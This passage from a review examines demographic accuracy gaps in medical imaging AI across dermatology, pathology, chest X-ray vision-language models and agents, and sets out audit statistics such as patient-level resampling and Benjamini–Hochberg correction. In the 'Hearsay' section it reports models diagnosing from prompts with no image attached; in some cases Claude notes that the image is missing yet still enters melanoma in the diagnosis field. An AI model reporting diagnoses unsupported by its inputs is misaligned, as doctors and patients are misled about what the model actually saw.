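The gap is less clear in current foundation models. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, trained linear probes on the frozen features of four encoders. DermLIP and MONET were trained on skin images and text, and DINOv3 on everyday photographs. The fourth was a conventional network that the researchers fine-tuned on HAM10000 and ISIC. They measured the gap in balanced accuracy between the best and worst of the three skin-type groups in DDI.

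They also measured how well probes on the same features sorted images into disease categories. They started with the tumours in HAM10000 and ISIC, then used SCIN, a crowdsourced collection mostly of non-tumour conditions such as inflammations and infections.

| | DDI: gap between skin types (95% interval) | HAM10000 and ISIC: accuracy | SCIN: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 0.14 (0.03–0.28) | 0.62 | 0.21 |
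| DermLIP | 0.14 (0.03–0.26) | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| MONET | 0.10 (0.02–0.20) | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3 | 0.18 (0.05–0.31) | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The gaps had no consistent direction, as the conventional network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. They were also close to what chance would produce. Each group had 55 to 77 test images, probably with about 17 cancers, so a model with the same true accuracy of 60% to 70% in every group would still show an average difference of about 0.12 between its best and worst results. The intervals exclude zero only because a best-to-worst gap can never be negative. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a gap in these models, but it is too small to rule one out.

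Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases affect performance more than skin tone does. The two effects are hard to compare, because the skin tone effect is a gap between groups in a two-way classification, while the disease effect is a drop between different sets of categories. SCIN also contains ordinary photographs instead of dermoscopic images. Still, the conventional network's fall from 0.62 to 0.21 is large, and it occurred even though the probe was trained on labelled SCIN images. The network's features barely distinguished the new conditions. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a similar result for the best algorithm in the 2019 ISIC challenge, whose balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on more varied images. Diagnoses missing from its training data were especially difficult.

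Training data that lacks certain diseases is also imbalanced, and this could indirectly produce a gap between skin tones. A model trained on images of skin cancer would do worse for a group of patients who mostly have eczema or infections, even if skin tone itself had no effect on the model's accuracy. Adding more images of skin cancer on dark skin would not help those patients.

Tests of general-purpose models are also small. Shah and Agarwal (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, gave 102 DDI images to GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and to three phone apps. On average, the four tools named the correct diagnosis for 25.0% of images of light skin, 22.1% of intermediate skin and 18.4% of dark skin. With 34 images per group, the difference between light and dark skin is about two images per tool. GPT-4o recognised 53% of the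 cancers as malignant on both light and dark skin.

Shah and Agarwal also cite a 2025 study by Lau and colleagues, in which ChatGPT was 81.2% accurate overall but its accuracy was 20% lower for people with skin of colour. That test was easier because it included melanomas but not ordinary moles, which look similar to melanomas. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), a dermatologist rated the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a language model for skin images, and the ratings differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin.

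### Problems with measuring skin tone

All of these comparisons use the Fitzpatrick scale, which dates from 1975. Kunwor and colleagues note that it measures the skin's response to ultraviolet light, not its pigmentation. Annotators who have only a photograph must guess the Fitzpatrick type, because a photograph shows the skin's colour but not how easily it burns.

The DDI labels are better than most. Daneshjou and colleagues combined notes from clinic visits with a review by two dermatologists, who disagreed with the notes on fewer than 1% of images, though consistent labels may still measure the wrong property.

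Random errors in skin-tone labels can hide much of a gap. If two groups have the same number of patients and the same number of cancers, and annotators assign 20% of each group to the other at random, a true gap of 10 points in sensitivity appears as 6. Other labelling errors could create an apparent gap. An underexposed photograph makes skin look darker and a lesion harder to diagnose, so annotators working from photographs may put many of the hardest images in the dark-skin group.

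Studies also divide the scale differently. DDI compares types I–II with types V–VI, while a meta-analysis that Alluhaibi cites gives a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for types I–III and 0.82 for types IV–VI. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which covers 18 studies, found lower accuracy in community clinics and on smartphone photographs. If more of the patients with dark skin come from those settings, the difference in setting explains part of the pooled gap.

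Raumanns and colleagues varied each sex's share of the training data while holding the rate of malignancy fixed. A similar experiment on skin tone would better test whether too few images of dark skin cause the gap. It would also need to match the types of cancer, which is difficult while so few images of biopsied lesions on dark skin are public.

### From a tissue slide to a diagnosis

Some pathology models classify cancers less accurately in Black patients, even though a pathologist normally cannot tell a patient's race from a tissue slide.

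A digital slide is too large for an encoder to process at once, so software removes the background and cuts the tissue into small patches. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used up to 100,000 patches per case and an encoder that turned each patch into 384 numbers. A second network then combines the patches' features into one representation of the case, which a classifier uses to make the diagnosis.

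The simplest method is to average the patches, as Akebli and Della Mea (2026) did in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* for whole slides. Attention pooling instead computes a weighted average. If patch *k* has features *h*ₖ and the network gives it a score *e*ₖ, the pooled features are

*z* = Σ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ, where *a*ₖ = exp(*e*ₖ) / Σ exp(*e*ⱼ)

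Suppose 10 of 1,000 patches contain a tumour. A plain average gives those 10 patches 1% of the total weight. If the network scores each tumour patch 5 points above the other patches, they get 60%.

The pooling network learns these scores from labelled slides, usually with one label for a whole slide or case. Accuracy can therefore be lower for a small group because the encoder produces poor features for that group's tissue, or because the pooling network gives too little weight to the patches that matter.

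### Race gaps in three cancer tasks

Vaidya, Chen and colleagues (2024), who released their code as *CPATH demographics*, tested pathology models on three tasks: identifying breast cancer subtypes, identifying lung cancer subtypes, and predicting whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, had a mutation in the gene *IDH1*, which affects how patients respond to treatment. According to *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, from the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, the researchers built the models with data from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many hospitals, and the EBRAINS brain tumour atlas. They tested them on slides from more than 4,300 patients in TCGA and at Mass General Brigham.

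The models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients in all three tasks. The gap was 3.7% for breast cancer, 10.9% for lung cancer and 16% for the *IDH1* mutation. Some groups had few patients, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

The training data were mostly from White patients. For example, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) used 941 lung cancer patients from TCGA, of whom 678 were White, 98 belonged to all other recorded groups combined and 165 had no recorded race. Vaidya and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight in training, but this narrowed the gaps only marginally. That result doesn't rule out a shortage of data as a cause, because giving the same few patients more weight adds no information about how tumours vary among Black patients.

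Replacing the encoder worked better. Vaidya and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a conventional network, with encoders pre-trained on tissue images, including the foundation model UNI. The foundation models reduced the gaps but did not close them. The features were therefore part of the problem, but better features could have helped in at least two ways. The encoder may have learned more about tissue from Black patients, or it may have become less sensitive to differences between laboratories. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* explains that pre-training on slides from many centres should make an encoder more robust to differences in staining and scanners, although current encoders still perform differently from site to site.

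*Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital, scanner, staining, tissue processing, tumour subtype and inconsistent labels as other possible contributors to such gaps. Hospital differences are a particular problem in TCGA. Chen and colleagues note that its hospitals differ in their patients' demographics and diseases, and that each hospital's slides have a distinctive look that remains detectable after software standardises the colours. A model can therefore use a hospital's staining as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

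Unfamiliar staining should lower accuracy for everyone at a new hospital, so it would produce a race gap at Mass General Brigham only if Black and White patients' slides differed there, for instance because different laboratories in the group had prepared them. Tumour subtype is harder to rule out, because a single category such as "lung adenocarcinoma" includes tumours that look quite different, and their mix may vary with race. The results of Vaidya and colleagues are consistent with Black patients being too rare in the training data, but they do not establish that this caused the gap. A direct test would vary the number of Black patients in the training data while keeping the hospitals and tumour types the same.

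### Race in slides from one health system

Chen and colleagues avoided most of the differences between hospitals by using 1.3 million slides from Mount Sinai, a New York health system that stains and scans its slides centrally. They trained models to predict self-reported race from tissue in 25 organs. AUROC averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.53 in the pancreas to 0.79 in skin. When they balanced the racial groups in training, the average fell only to 0.64, so unequal group sizes had not created the signal. When they trained on groups of cases with similar diagnoses, the AUROC for skin was still 0.73.

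As with X-rays, predicting race from tissue images does not show that diagnostic models use racial information. The signal is much weaker than in chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues predicted race with an AUROC of at least 0.91. If the findings of Jones and colleagues on group separability carry over to tissue, this weaker signal will make it harder for a pathology model to learn a separate rule for each race. In TCGA, however, differences in staining between hospitals could make race easier to predict than it was at Mount Sinai.

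### FAIR-Path

Caruso's *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* describes the broadest comparison of pathology models, a December 2025 study of 20 types of cancer by a team led from Harvard Medical School. The team tested four models and found unequal accuracy by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients. Testing every task for all three attributes at the usual 5% significance level would produce at least one significant gap by chance in about 14% of tasks, so chance alone probably does not explain the result.

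The researchers think unequal sample sizes are one cause, but they also found gaps between groups with comparable numbers of samples. They suggest that the models become better at diagnosing some cancers in the groups where those cancers are more common, and that the models may also rely on signs of mutations that are more frequent in one group's tumours.

As an example of the second mechanism, suppose a model detects 95% of tumours with a certain mutation and 75% of those without it. If the mutation occurs in 50% of one group's tumours and 20% of another's, the model's sensitivity is 85% in the first group and 79% in the second. Training on the same number of slides from each group would not remove this gap unless the model also became better at recognising tumours without the mutation.

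The team's correction, FAIR-Path, trains the model with an added contrastive loss, which separates the features of different cancer types and reduces the differences between demographic groups. Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the gaps by about 88%, while *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the reduction as "up to 88.5%", so it could have been smaller in some tasks. An 88% reduction would shrink a gap of 10 percentage points to about 1 point.

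FAIR-Path narrowed the gaps without data from a more representative set of patients, so collecting such data is not the only remedy. Imbalanced data may still have helped cause the gaps, because a change in training can compensate for a shortage of examples. The result is also only weak evidence that the models had been using race itself. Where race is correlated with hospital or tumour subtype, making the groups' features more similar also removes some information about staining or subtype, which may explain the improvement.

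## Models that write reports and answer questions about images

A generative image-text model can write a radiology report or answer a doctor's question about a scan, instead of producing a score for each disease. This adds two possible sources of unequal accuracy: what the model has learned from text about who gets which disease, and any information about the patient in the prompt.

### From image to sentence

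These models have an encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into features, and the connector converts the features into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) describes how MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, turns each image into 256 tokens. The language model processes them together with the user's instruction and writes its answer one token at a time. For an image *x* and an instruction *u*, *FairLLaVA* gives the probability of a report with tokens *r*₁, *r*₂, … as

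*p*(*r* | *x*, *u*) = Π *p*(*r*ₜ | *x*, *u*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of each token the radiologist wrote. Much of a report is predictable from its earlier words, so a model can score well in training without using the image much. *MIRAGE* (2026) suggests that some models learn to ignore the image and rely on prior knowledge.

When asked whether a disease is present, the model in effect answers "yes" if that token is more probable than "no", which is an untuned decision threshold of 0.5. If the model has learned that a disease is rarer in one group, it can answer "no" for that group and "yes" for another on the same evidence, as a conventional classifier can.

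A conventional classifier can learn disease rates only from its training images and labels, but a language model can also learn them from any text it is trained on. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often disease names and demographic words occur within 100 words of each other in training text. Hispanic people were underrepresented for nearly all the diseases. For tuberculosis, their share of the mentions was well below both their real share of cases and GPT-4's estimate of that share, so a model's estimates do not simply match the word counts.

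### How strongly text affects the answers

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that received only the questions got 55.3% right and outscored two of the five image-text models. One of those two, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" every time. When the researchers substituted an X-ray for which the opposite answer was correct, the three models that did use the images still did not change about half of the answers they had first got right.

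Text in the prompt can also override the image. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) had ten models choose among 12 labels for 240 chest X-rays. GPT-5.5 was correct on 30.4% when given only the image, 70.8% with an accurate preliminary note and 10.8% with a misleading one. When misleading text turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the text 74.6% of the time. For misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray, the figure was 17.6%. Demographic words may have far smaller effects, because a patient's race or sex is a much weaker hint than a note suggesting the wrong disease. Such words may also help, since Yang and colleagues found that naming the patient's group in CheXzero's prompts narrowed some gaps.

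### A balanced test of five models

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, looked for demographic gaps with a test set drawn from the NIH's ChestX-ray14 archive. The set has 72 images for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands (up to 40, 40 to 60, and over 60), seven findings and two labels (present or absent), for a total of 6,048 items from 4,054 patients. Five open models answered one yes-or-no question per item.

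No gap by sex or age was significant after correcting for 16 tests. The tests could reliably detect differences of about 5 percentage points. The archive does not record race. Differences between diagnoses were much larger. The table gives sensitivity for four of the models, in percent, with 432 positive images per finding.

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
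| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Pleural effusion | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Infiltration | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" to almost every question. MedGemma had high sensitivity for atelectasis but also reported it in 68% of the images without it.

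The built-in threshold explains some of these failures. When Kale and Bajwa ranked the pneumothorax images by how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", MedGemma's AUROC was 0.795, so a lower threshold would have found many of the cases it missed. Qwen's was only 0.586, so a new threshold would have helped it much less. A larger Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, detected only 4.4% of the pneumothorax cases.

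The absence of demographic gaps is only limited evidence that the models are equally accurate across groups. A model that always answers "no" is exactly 50% accurate in every group on this test, so the three models that nearly always answered "no" were unlikely to show a gap. The overall comparison can also hide a gap in one disease. With 216 positive images from each sex for each finding, the test can reliably detect only sensitivity gaps of about 13 percentage points or more.

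If the tests compared accuracy, they could also have failed to detect a shift in scores, because a drop in false alarms can offset a rise in missed cases when half of the images are positive.

### Why balancing the test matters

In an ordinary archive, the mix of diseases differs between groups, so a model that detects some diseases better than others will miss a larger share of cases in some groups than in others. Suppose MedGemma had the sensitivities in the table in every group. It would detect 83% of cases in a group with 80% atelectasis and 20% pneumothorax, but 66% in a group with equal numbers of both. This 17-point gap would disappear on Kale and Bajwa's test because every group has the same mix of findings.

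In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, the largest difference in accuracy between men and women was 5.9 points, in a language model that received no images. The X-rays cannot have caused this gap, so it must come from chance or differences between the questions.

A balanced test measures whether a model detects the same disease equally well in different groups. An unbalanced test is closer to what patients experience, because a group with more pneumothorax would have more missed disease. If the model learned in training to shift its scores between groups, balancing the test does not remove that shift.

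Kale and Bajwa did not balance everything, so severity and label errors could still differ between groups. They also had to drop pneumonia and merge the two oldest age bands, because the archive had only five images of men over 80 with pneumonia. A shortage of images from one group can therefore prevent researchers from testing a model on that group, as well as developers from training one on it.

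### Gaps in written reports

Reports are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers, because a radiologist can describe the same X-ray in many ways. *FairLLaVA* scores reports with GREEN, which is based on clinically significant errors; higher scores are better. On MIMIC-CXR, the report-writing model LLaVA-Rad scored 35.8 overall, with gaps between the best- and worst-scoring groups of 16.9 points for age, 8.0 for race and 2.3 for sex. MedGemma-4B had smaller gaps (5.6, 3.0 and 1.7) but scored only 20.0 overall, and a model that scores low for every group has less room for a gap.

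*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more equal results for UniRG-CXR, a model trained on over 560,000 examinations from more than 80 institutions. On images from Stanford, the ranges of its scores overlapped across sex, age and racial groups. The two studies used different archives and measures, so comparing them does not show that more varied training data helped. Both also judged the generated reports against radiologists' reports, so a model got no credit for finding disease that the radiologist missed.

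### Diagnoses without an image

Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, isolated the effect of demographic words by leaving out the image. Each prompt said that one image was attached, although none was, and asked for a diagnosis. Twelve versions of the prompt described the patient in a phrase such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", and one gave no description. Vohra tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three image types: chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photos of skin moles. Each version was repeated 100 times per model and image type, which produced 11,700 responses.

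GPT-5.4 gave diagnoses for every description. The table lists its most frequent diagnosis for each of eight descriptions, with the percentage of responses that included it.

| Description | Chest X-ray | Skin mole |
|---|---|---|
| White man, 32 | Pneumothorax (54%) | Harmless mole (47%) |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis (53%) | Harmless mole (42%) |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77%) | Harmless mole (43%) |
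| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis (77%) | Harmless mole (50%) |
| White man, 65 | Chronic obstructive lung disease (41%) | Melanoma (40%) |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia (43%) | Melanoma (30%) |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis (34%) | Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth (58%) |
| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis (34%) | Seborrhoeic keratosis (47%) |

Claude usually declined to give a diagnosis, but it diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses for the 65-year-old white man. It always declined when given no description, and also when Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" for the same man, so the effect depended on a particular combination of words. Gemini rarely gave a diagnosis.

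Rewording the prompt changed the answers much less than changing the description of the patient did. Vohra measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answers in common. GPT-5.4's chest X-ray answers about the young Black man had a divergence of 0.59 from its answers when the prompt didn't describe the patient. Between different wordings of the prompt about him, the divergence was at most 0.04.

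Some of these differences follow real disease rates. Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans. Vohra notes that the experiment cannot distinguish bias from an accurate estimate of prevalence. But sarcoidosis is rare in every group, so an accurate estimate would hardly justify naming it in 77% of responses.

In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. Software that reads only that field could pass the diagnosis on to a doctor without the explanation.

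### Changed answers and unequal accuracy

Vohra's study shows that demographic words change a model's answers. It cannot show that the model is less accurate for any group, because it used no images or real patients and so had no correct diagnoses to check the answers against. Suppose a doctor submits the same 100 X-rays twice, describing the patients first as White and then as Black, and ten answers change. If five become wrong and five become right, accuracy is the same. A model that never receives any words about race can also be less accurate for Black patients, for example because of its training labels.

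*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, an audit of 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, also examines changes in the models' answers. Kale and Bajwa tested for unequal accuracy, as did the two studies of written reports.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published cases, presenting each case with eight combinations of race and sex. Only the stated race and sex changed, so any effect on accuracy came from them. Ten comparisons found significantly lower accuracy for a racial or ethnic group, four of them for Black patients. If each of these results were equally likely to fall on any of the four groups, a given group would have at least four of the ten about 22% of the time, so there is little evidence that Black patients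 fared worst.

The differences also depended on the prompt. Basic prompts produced ten significant demographic differences, while prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced none. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) proposes considering fairness when choosing worked examples to include in a prompt.

### Dividing up the disparity of an agent

An agent adds more steps at which groups can be treated differently. In MedRAX, a chest X-ray agent, a language model called the driver plans the work. It can use six kinds of tool, including a disease classifier, a report generator and a segmentation tool, which outlines parts of the image. *DUCX* (Xu, Jin and Li, 2026) tested MedRAX with five drivers on 2,500 existing multiple-choice questions and 2,000 new ones based on MIMIC-CXR.

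The overall accuracy gaps were small. With four of the drivers, accuracy differed by 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points between patients under 60 and older ones, and chance would produce an average gap of about 2 points in samples of this size. Differences in equalised odds were as large as 20.8 points. But if Xu and colleagues calculated equalised odds over the answer options, as their notation suggests, the measure has little clinical meaning, because a letter such as C stands for a different answer in every question.

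They then examined three stages separately. Tool exposure bias is the accuracy gap among questions for which the agent used a particular tool *A*:

gap(*A*) = accuracy(group 1 | *A* used) − accuracy(group 2 | *A* used)

The accuracy gap between groups reached 50 points for the segmentation tool, while the gaps for the classifier stayed near zero. A gap this large can come from very few questions. If the agent used the tool for ten men and ten women, five more correct answers for one sex would be enough. The tool also may not be the cause, because the agent may use it on harder questions for one group.

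Tool transition bias measures how the order in which the agent uses its tools differs between groups. For each group, Xu and colleagues estimated the probability that tool *j* follows tool *i*, then subtracted one group's probabilities from the other's. If the classifier followed the visualisation tool in 30% of cases for men and 20% for women, the difference would be 0.10. They found that this sequence was more common for men in the MIMIC-CXR questions, and that the order of tools differed more by sex than by age. The order may differ because the patients have different diseases, and a different order does not necessarily lead to a worse answer.

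Reasoning bias was measured partly by comparing the wording of the final answers. With Qwen3-VL as the driver, answers about one sex contained on average 5.3 more hedging words, such as "possibly", than answers about the other. The 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 14.4, so a few very long answers may account for much of the difference. With Qwen3, the gap was about 0.1 words. A separate language model also graded the reasoning, and its average grades differed by at most 0.28 points between groups.

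The three measures use different units (percentage points of accuracy, probabilities, and word counts or grades), so they do not add up to the overall gap. DUCX can identify a stage worth investigating, but not the share of the disparity that arises there. Only the overall and tool exposure results concern accuracy. The other two show that the agent handled the groups' cases differently, but the images and questions also differed, so these results do not isolate the effect of a demographic word.

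### What is known about the training data

For most of these models, outsiders cannot calculate what share of the training data comes from each demographic group. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data. Google has published more about MedGemma. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists more than 33 million medical image-text pairs for the encoder, of which 32.6 million are patches of tissue slides and only 635,000 come from other types of image. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists the data that Google added for the next version, including 605,732 chest X-ray examples from a hospital system in India and 25,560 skin examples from Japan. The report gives the source and number of these examples, but not the patients' sex, age or race.

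Even a full count of patients would describe only the image data. The language model also learned from general text, where a group's representation could mean how often the text mentions the group, how often it links the group to a disease, or how accurate those links are.

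## Measuring a gap reliably, and what product makers report

Many published gaps depend on small numbers of patients, such as the 48 cancers on dark skin in the DDI photographs. An audit therefore has to measure the gap between groups and estimate how large a gap would appear by chance. Lotfinia and colleagues did both for 133 models and checked how often their procedure finds a gap when none exists.

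### The steps of an audit

An audit needs AUROC as well as measures that depend on the threshold, such as sensitivity and the false positive rate (FPR). The gap between the best and worst group results tends to grow with the number of groups. Even if a model is equally accurate for everyone and each group's result has the same standard error, the expected gap is still 1.1 standard errors with two groups, 2.1 with four and 2.7 with seven. Finer groups also contain fewer patients, which makes the standard errors larger.

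Next, the auditor sets the decision threshold on separate validation images and keeps it fixed. A threshold chosen on the test images would partly fit chance patterns in that sample. To get their sensitivity of 80%, Lotfinia and colleagues set the threshold at the 20th percentile of scores among validation images that showed the finding.

The auditor then calculates the measure for each group on the test images. If *m*ⱼ is the result in group *j*, the gap is

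Δ = maxⱼ *m*ⱼ − minⱼ *m*ⱼ

With FPRs of 20%, 24% and 27% in three groups, the gap is 7 percentage points.

To estimate the gap expected by chance, software draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as before. Each time it draws a patient, it includes all of that patient's images. Let *m*ⱼ\* be the result for group *j* in this new sample. Any real difference between the groups will also be present in the new sample, so the software first subtracts each group's original result:

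Δ° = maxⱼ (*m*ⱼ\* − *m*ⱼ) − minⱼ (*m*ⱼ\* − *m*ⱼ)

Suppose the three groups have FPRs of 22%, 23% and 28% in one resample. They have moved by +2, −1 and +1 points, so Δ° is 3 points. The software repeats this 1,000 times, and the average Δ° is the gap expected by chance. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of resamples with Δ° ≥ Δ) / (1 + number of resamples)

If 12 of the 1,000 resamples had a Δ° of at least 7 points, *p* would be 13/1,001, or 0.013. With 1,000 resamples, the smallest possible *p* is about 0.001, so this method cannot produce a value as small as the 10⁻²⁰⁶ that Yang and colleagues reported.

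An audit of many models and findings also needs a correction for the number of tests. If no real gaps existed, about 6 of 117 tests would still have a *p*-value below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts all *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The auditor counts the largest *p*-value within its limit, and all smaller ones, as significant. For *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.024, 0.06 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. The method aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5%.

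Finally, the auditor should report results for each hospital separately. Suppose a model has an FPR of 10% for everyone at one hospital and 30% for everyone at another. If all of group A and a fifth of group B come from the first hospital, the pooled FPRs are 10% and 26%, even though there is no gap at either hospital. Pooling probably had some effect on a gap that Lotfinia and colleagues report. On the pooled chest data, a RAD-DINO probe for pneumothorax had an FPR of 34% on images of Asian patients and 11% on images of Hispanic patients, and the two groups came mostly from different hospitals.

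If a gap is not significant, the auditor should also report how large it would have had to be to reach significance. Lotfinia and colleagues calculate this threshold as the average Δ° plus 1.645 times its standard deviation. For AUROC gaps between skin types, the median threshold was 0.074 before correcting for multiple tests, so there could be a fairly large gap even though they found no significant one.

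### Counting images instead of patients

Resampling patients matters because a model tends to make similar errors on different images of the same person. The MIMIC-CXR test set had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, or about four each. If the model gives the same result on all four of a patient's images, the four images contain only as much information as one, and the true standard error is twice what an auditor would calculate by treating every image as independent.

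Lotfinia and colleagues measured the effect by shuffling the recorded races among the patients 100 times, so that the groups differed only by chance. After each shuffle, they tested for gaps in 13 findings with two encoders. A valid method should give a *p*-value below 0.05 in about 5% of these tests.

| Share of tests with *p* below 0.05 | Patients resampled | Images counted |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6.2% | 13.3% |
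| Sensitivity | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| FPR | 5.2% | 52.0% |

Counting images rather than patients made more than half of the false positive rate (FPR) tests significant where no real gap existed. FPR is probably affected most because a patient usually has more images without a given finding than with it. The choice of method mattered less with the real patient groups. Of 1,404 gaps by race, sex, age and insurance, 911 were significant when the researchers resampled patients and 1,036 when they counted images.

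An auditor can't always resample patients. Four of the ten datasets in the study, including VinDr-CXR and DDI, have no patient identifiers, so an outside auditor can't tell which images belong to the same person.

### Published gaps compared with chance

Lotfinia and colleagues also tried to check gaps that other researchers had published. They gathered 22 studies, but only nine gave both numerical results for each group and enough information to work out the group sizes. They used these nine to estimate the gap expected by chance, and enlarged the estimate for chest X-rays to allow for repeated images. The table gives some examples in percentage points, with AUROC multiplied by 100 and the *p*-values corrected for multiple tests.

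| Study and measure | Gap | Expected by chance | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari: FPR for "no finding", by race and sex | 12.2 | 3.6 | 0.003 |
| Glocker: sensitivity for effusion in MIMIC-CXR, by race | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.069 |
| Lotter: sensitivity with a threshold per view, by race | 4.2 | 1.6 | 0.030 |
| Daneshjou: DeepDerm's sensitivity, by skin tone | 46.0 | 8.4 | 0.001 |
| Daneshjou: HAM 10000's AUROC, by skin tone | 15.0 | 5.2 | 0.157 |
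| Vaidya: sensitivity for gliomas with the *IDH1* mutation, by race | 29.5 | 12.8 | 0.036 |
| Vaidya: sensitivity for gliomas without it, by race | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.524 |

The underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported is more than three times what chance would produce. The glioma results are much less certain. The smallest racial group had 15 patients with the mutation and 9 without it, so chance would produce a gap of about 12 points even if the model were equally accurate for every group.

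Of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or FPR, 36 were significant. Of the 21 from chest X-rays, 16 remained significant after allowing for repeated images. Only one of the 34 AUROC gaps was significant under the usual formula for AUROC uncertainty, and none was under a more conservative formula. This seems to confirm that model performance differs between groups mainly at the decision threshold, as the researchers had found in their own chest models.

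The evidence about AUROC is weaker than it would be if the 34 gaps were independent, because 20 of them come from one study of pancreatic cancer on CT scans. That study tested ten versions of a model on the same patients, with only 75 in the smallest age group. The tests could also easily miss a real gap. In simulations where one group's AUROC was 10 points lower, the cautious formula detected the difference in 37% of studies in the median setting, and the usual formula in 71%. But the usual formula also had too high a false-positive rate in some settings, up to 31%. The 15-point skin-tone gap for HAM 10000 would have a *p*-value of about 0.02 if it were the only test, so the re-analysis is not a good reason to dismiss it.

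### Nine models and three measures

An auditor's conclusion can depend on the choice of measure, even when the statistics are careful. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from a competition run by the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American research archive. The models scored the severity of COVID-19 in the lungs from 0 to 24 on portable chest X-rays of 814 patients. For each model, the researchers compared each of 12 patient groups with the largest group in its category, such as Black patients with White patients.

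They used three measures. The first was the difference in quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the model's scores with the radiologists':

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

On the first measure, κ, a group counted as affected if its value differed significantly from the reference group's. The second measure was the difference in sensitivity, and the third was the average of the differences in sensitivity and FPR. For both, scores above 4 counted as moderate or severe disease, and a group counted as affected if the difference exceeded 10 percentage points, whether or not it was statistically significant.

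| Model | AUROC | Groups affected: κ | Groups affected: sensitivity | Groups affected: sensitivity and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner) | 0.95 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The winning model had no affected groups by κ but three by each of the other measures, while the runner-up had one by κ and none by the others. A buyer who wanted the more even model could justify choosing either, depending on the measure.

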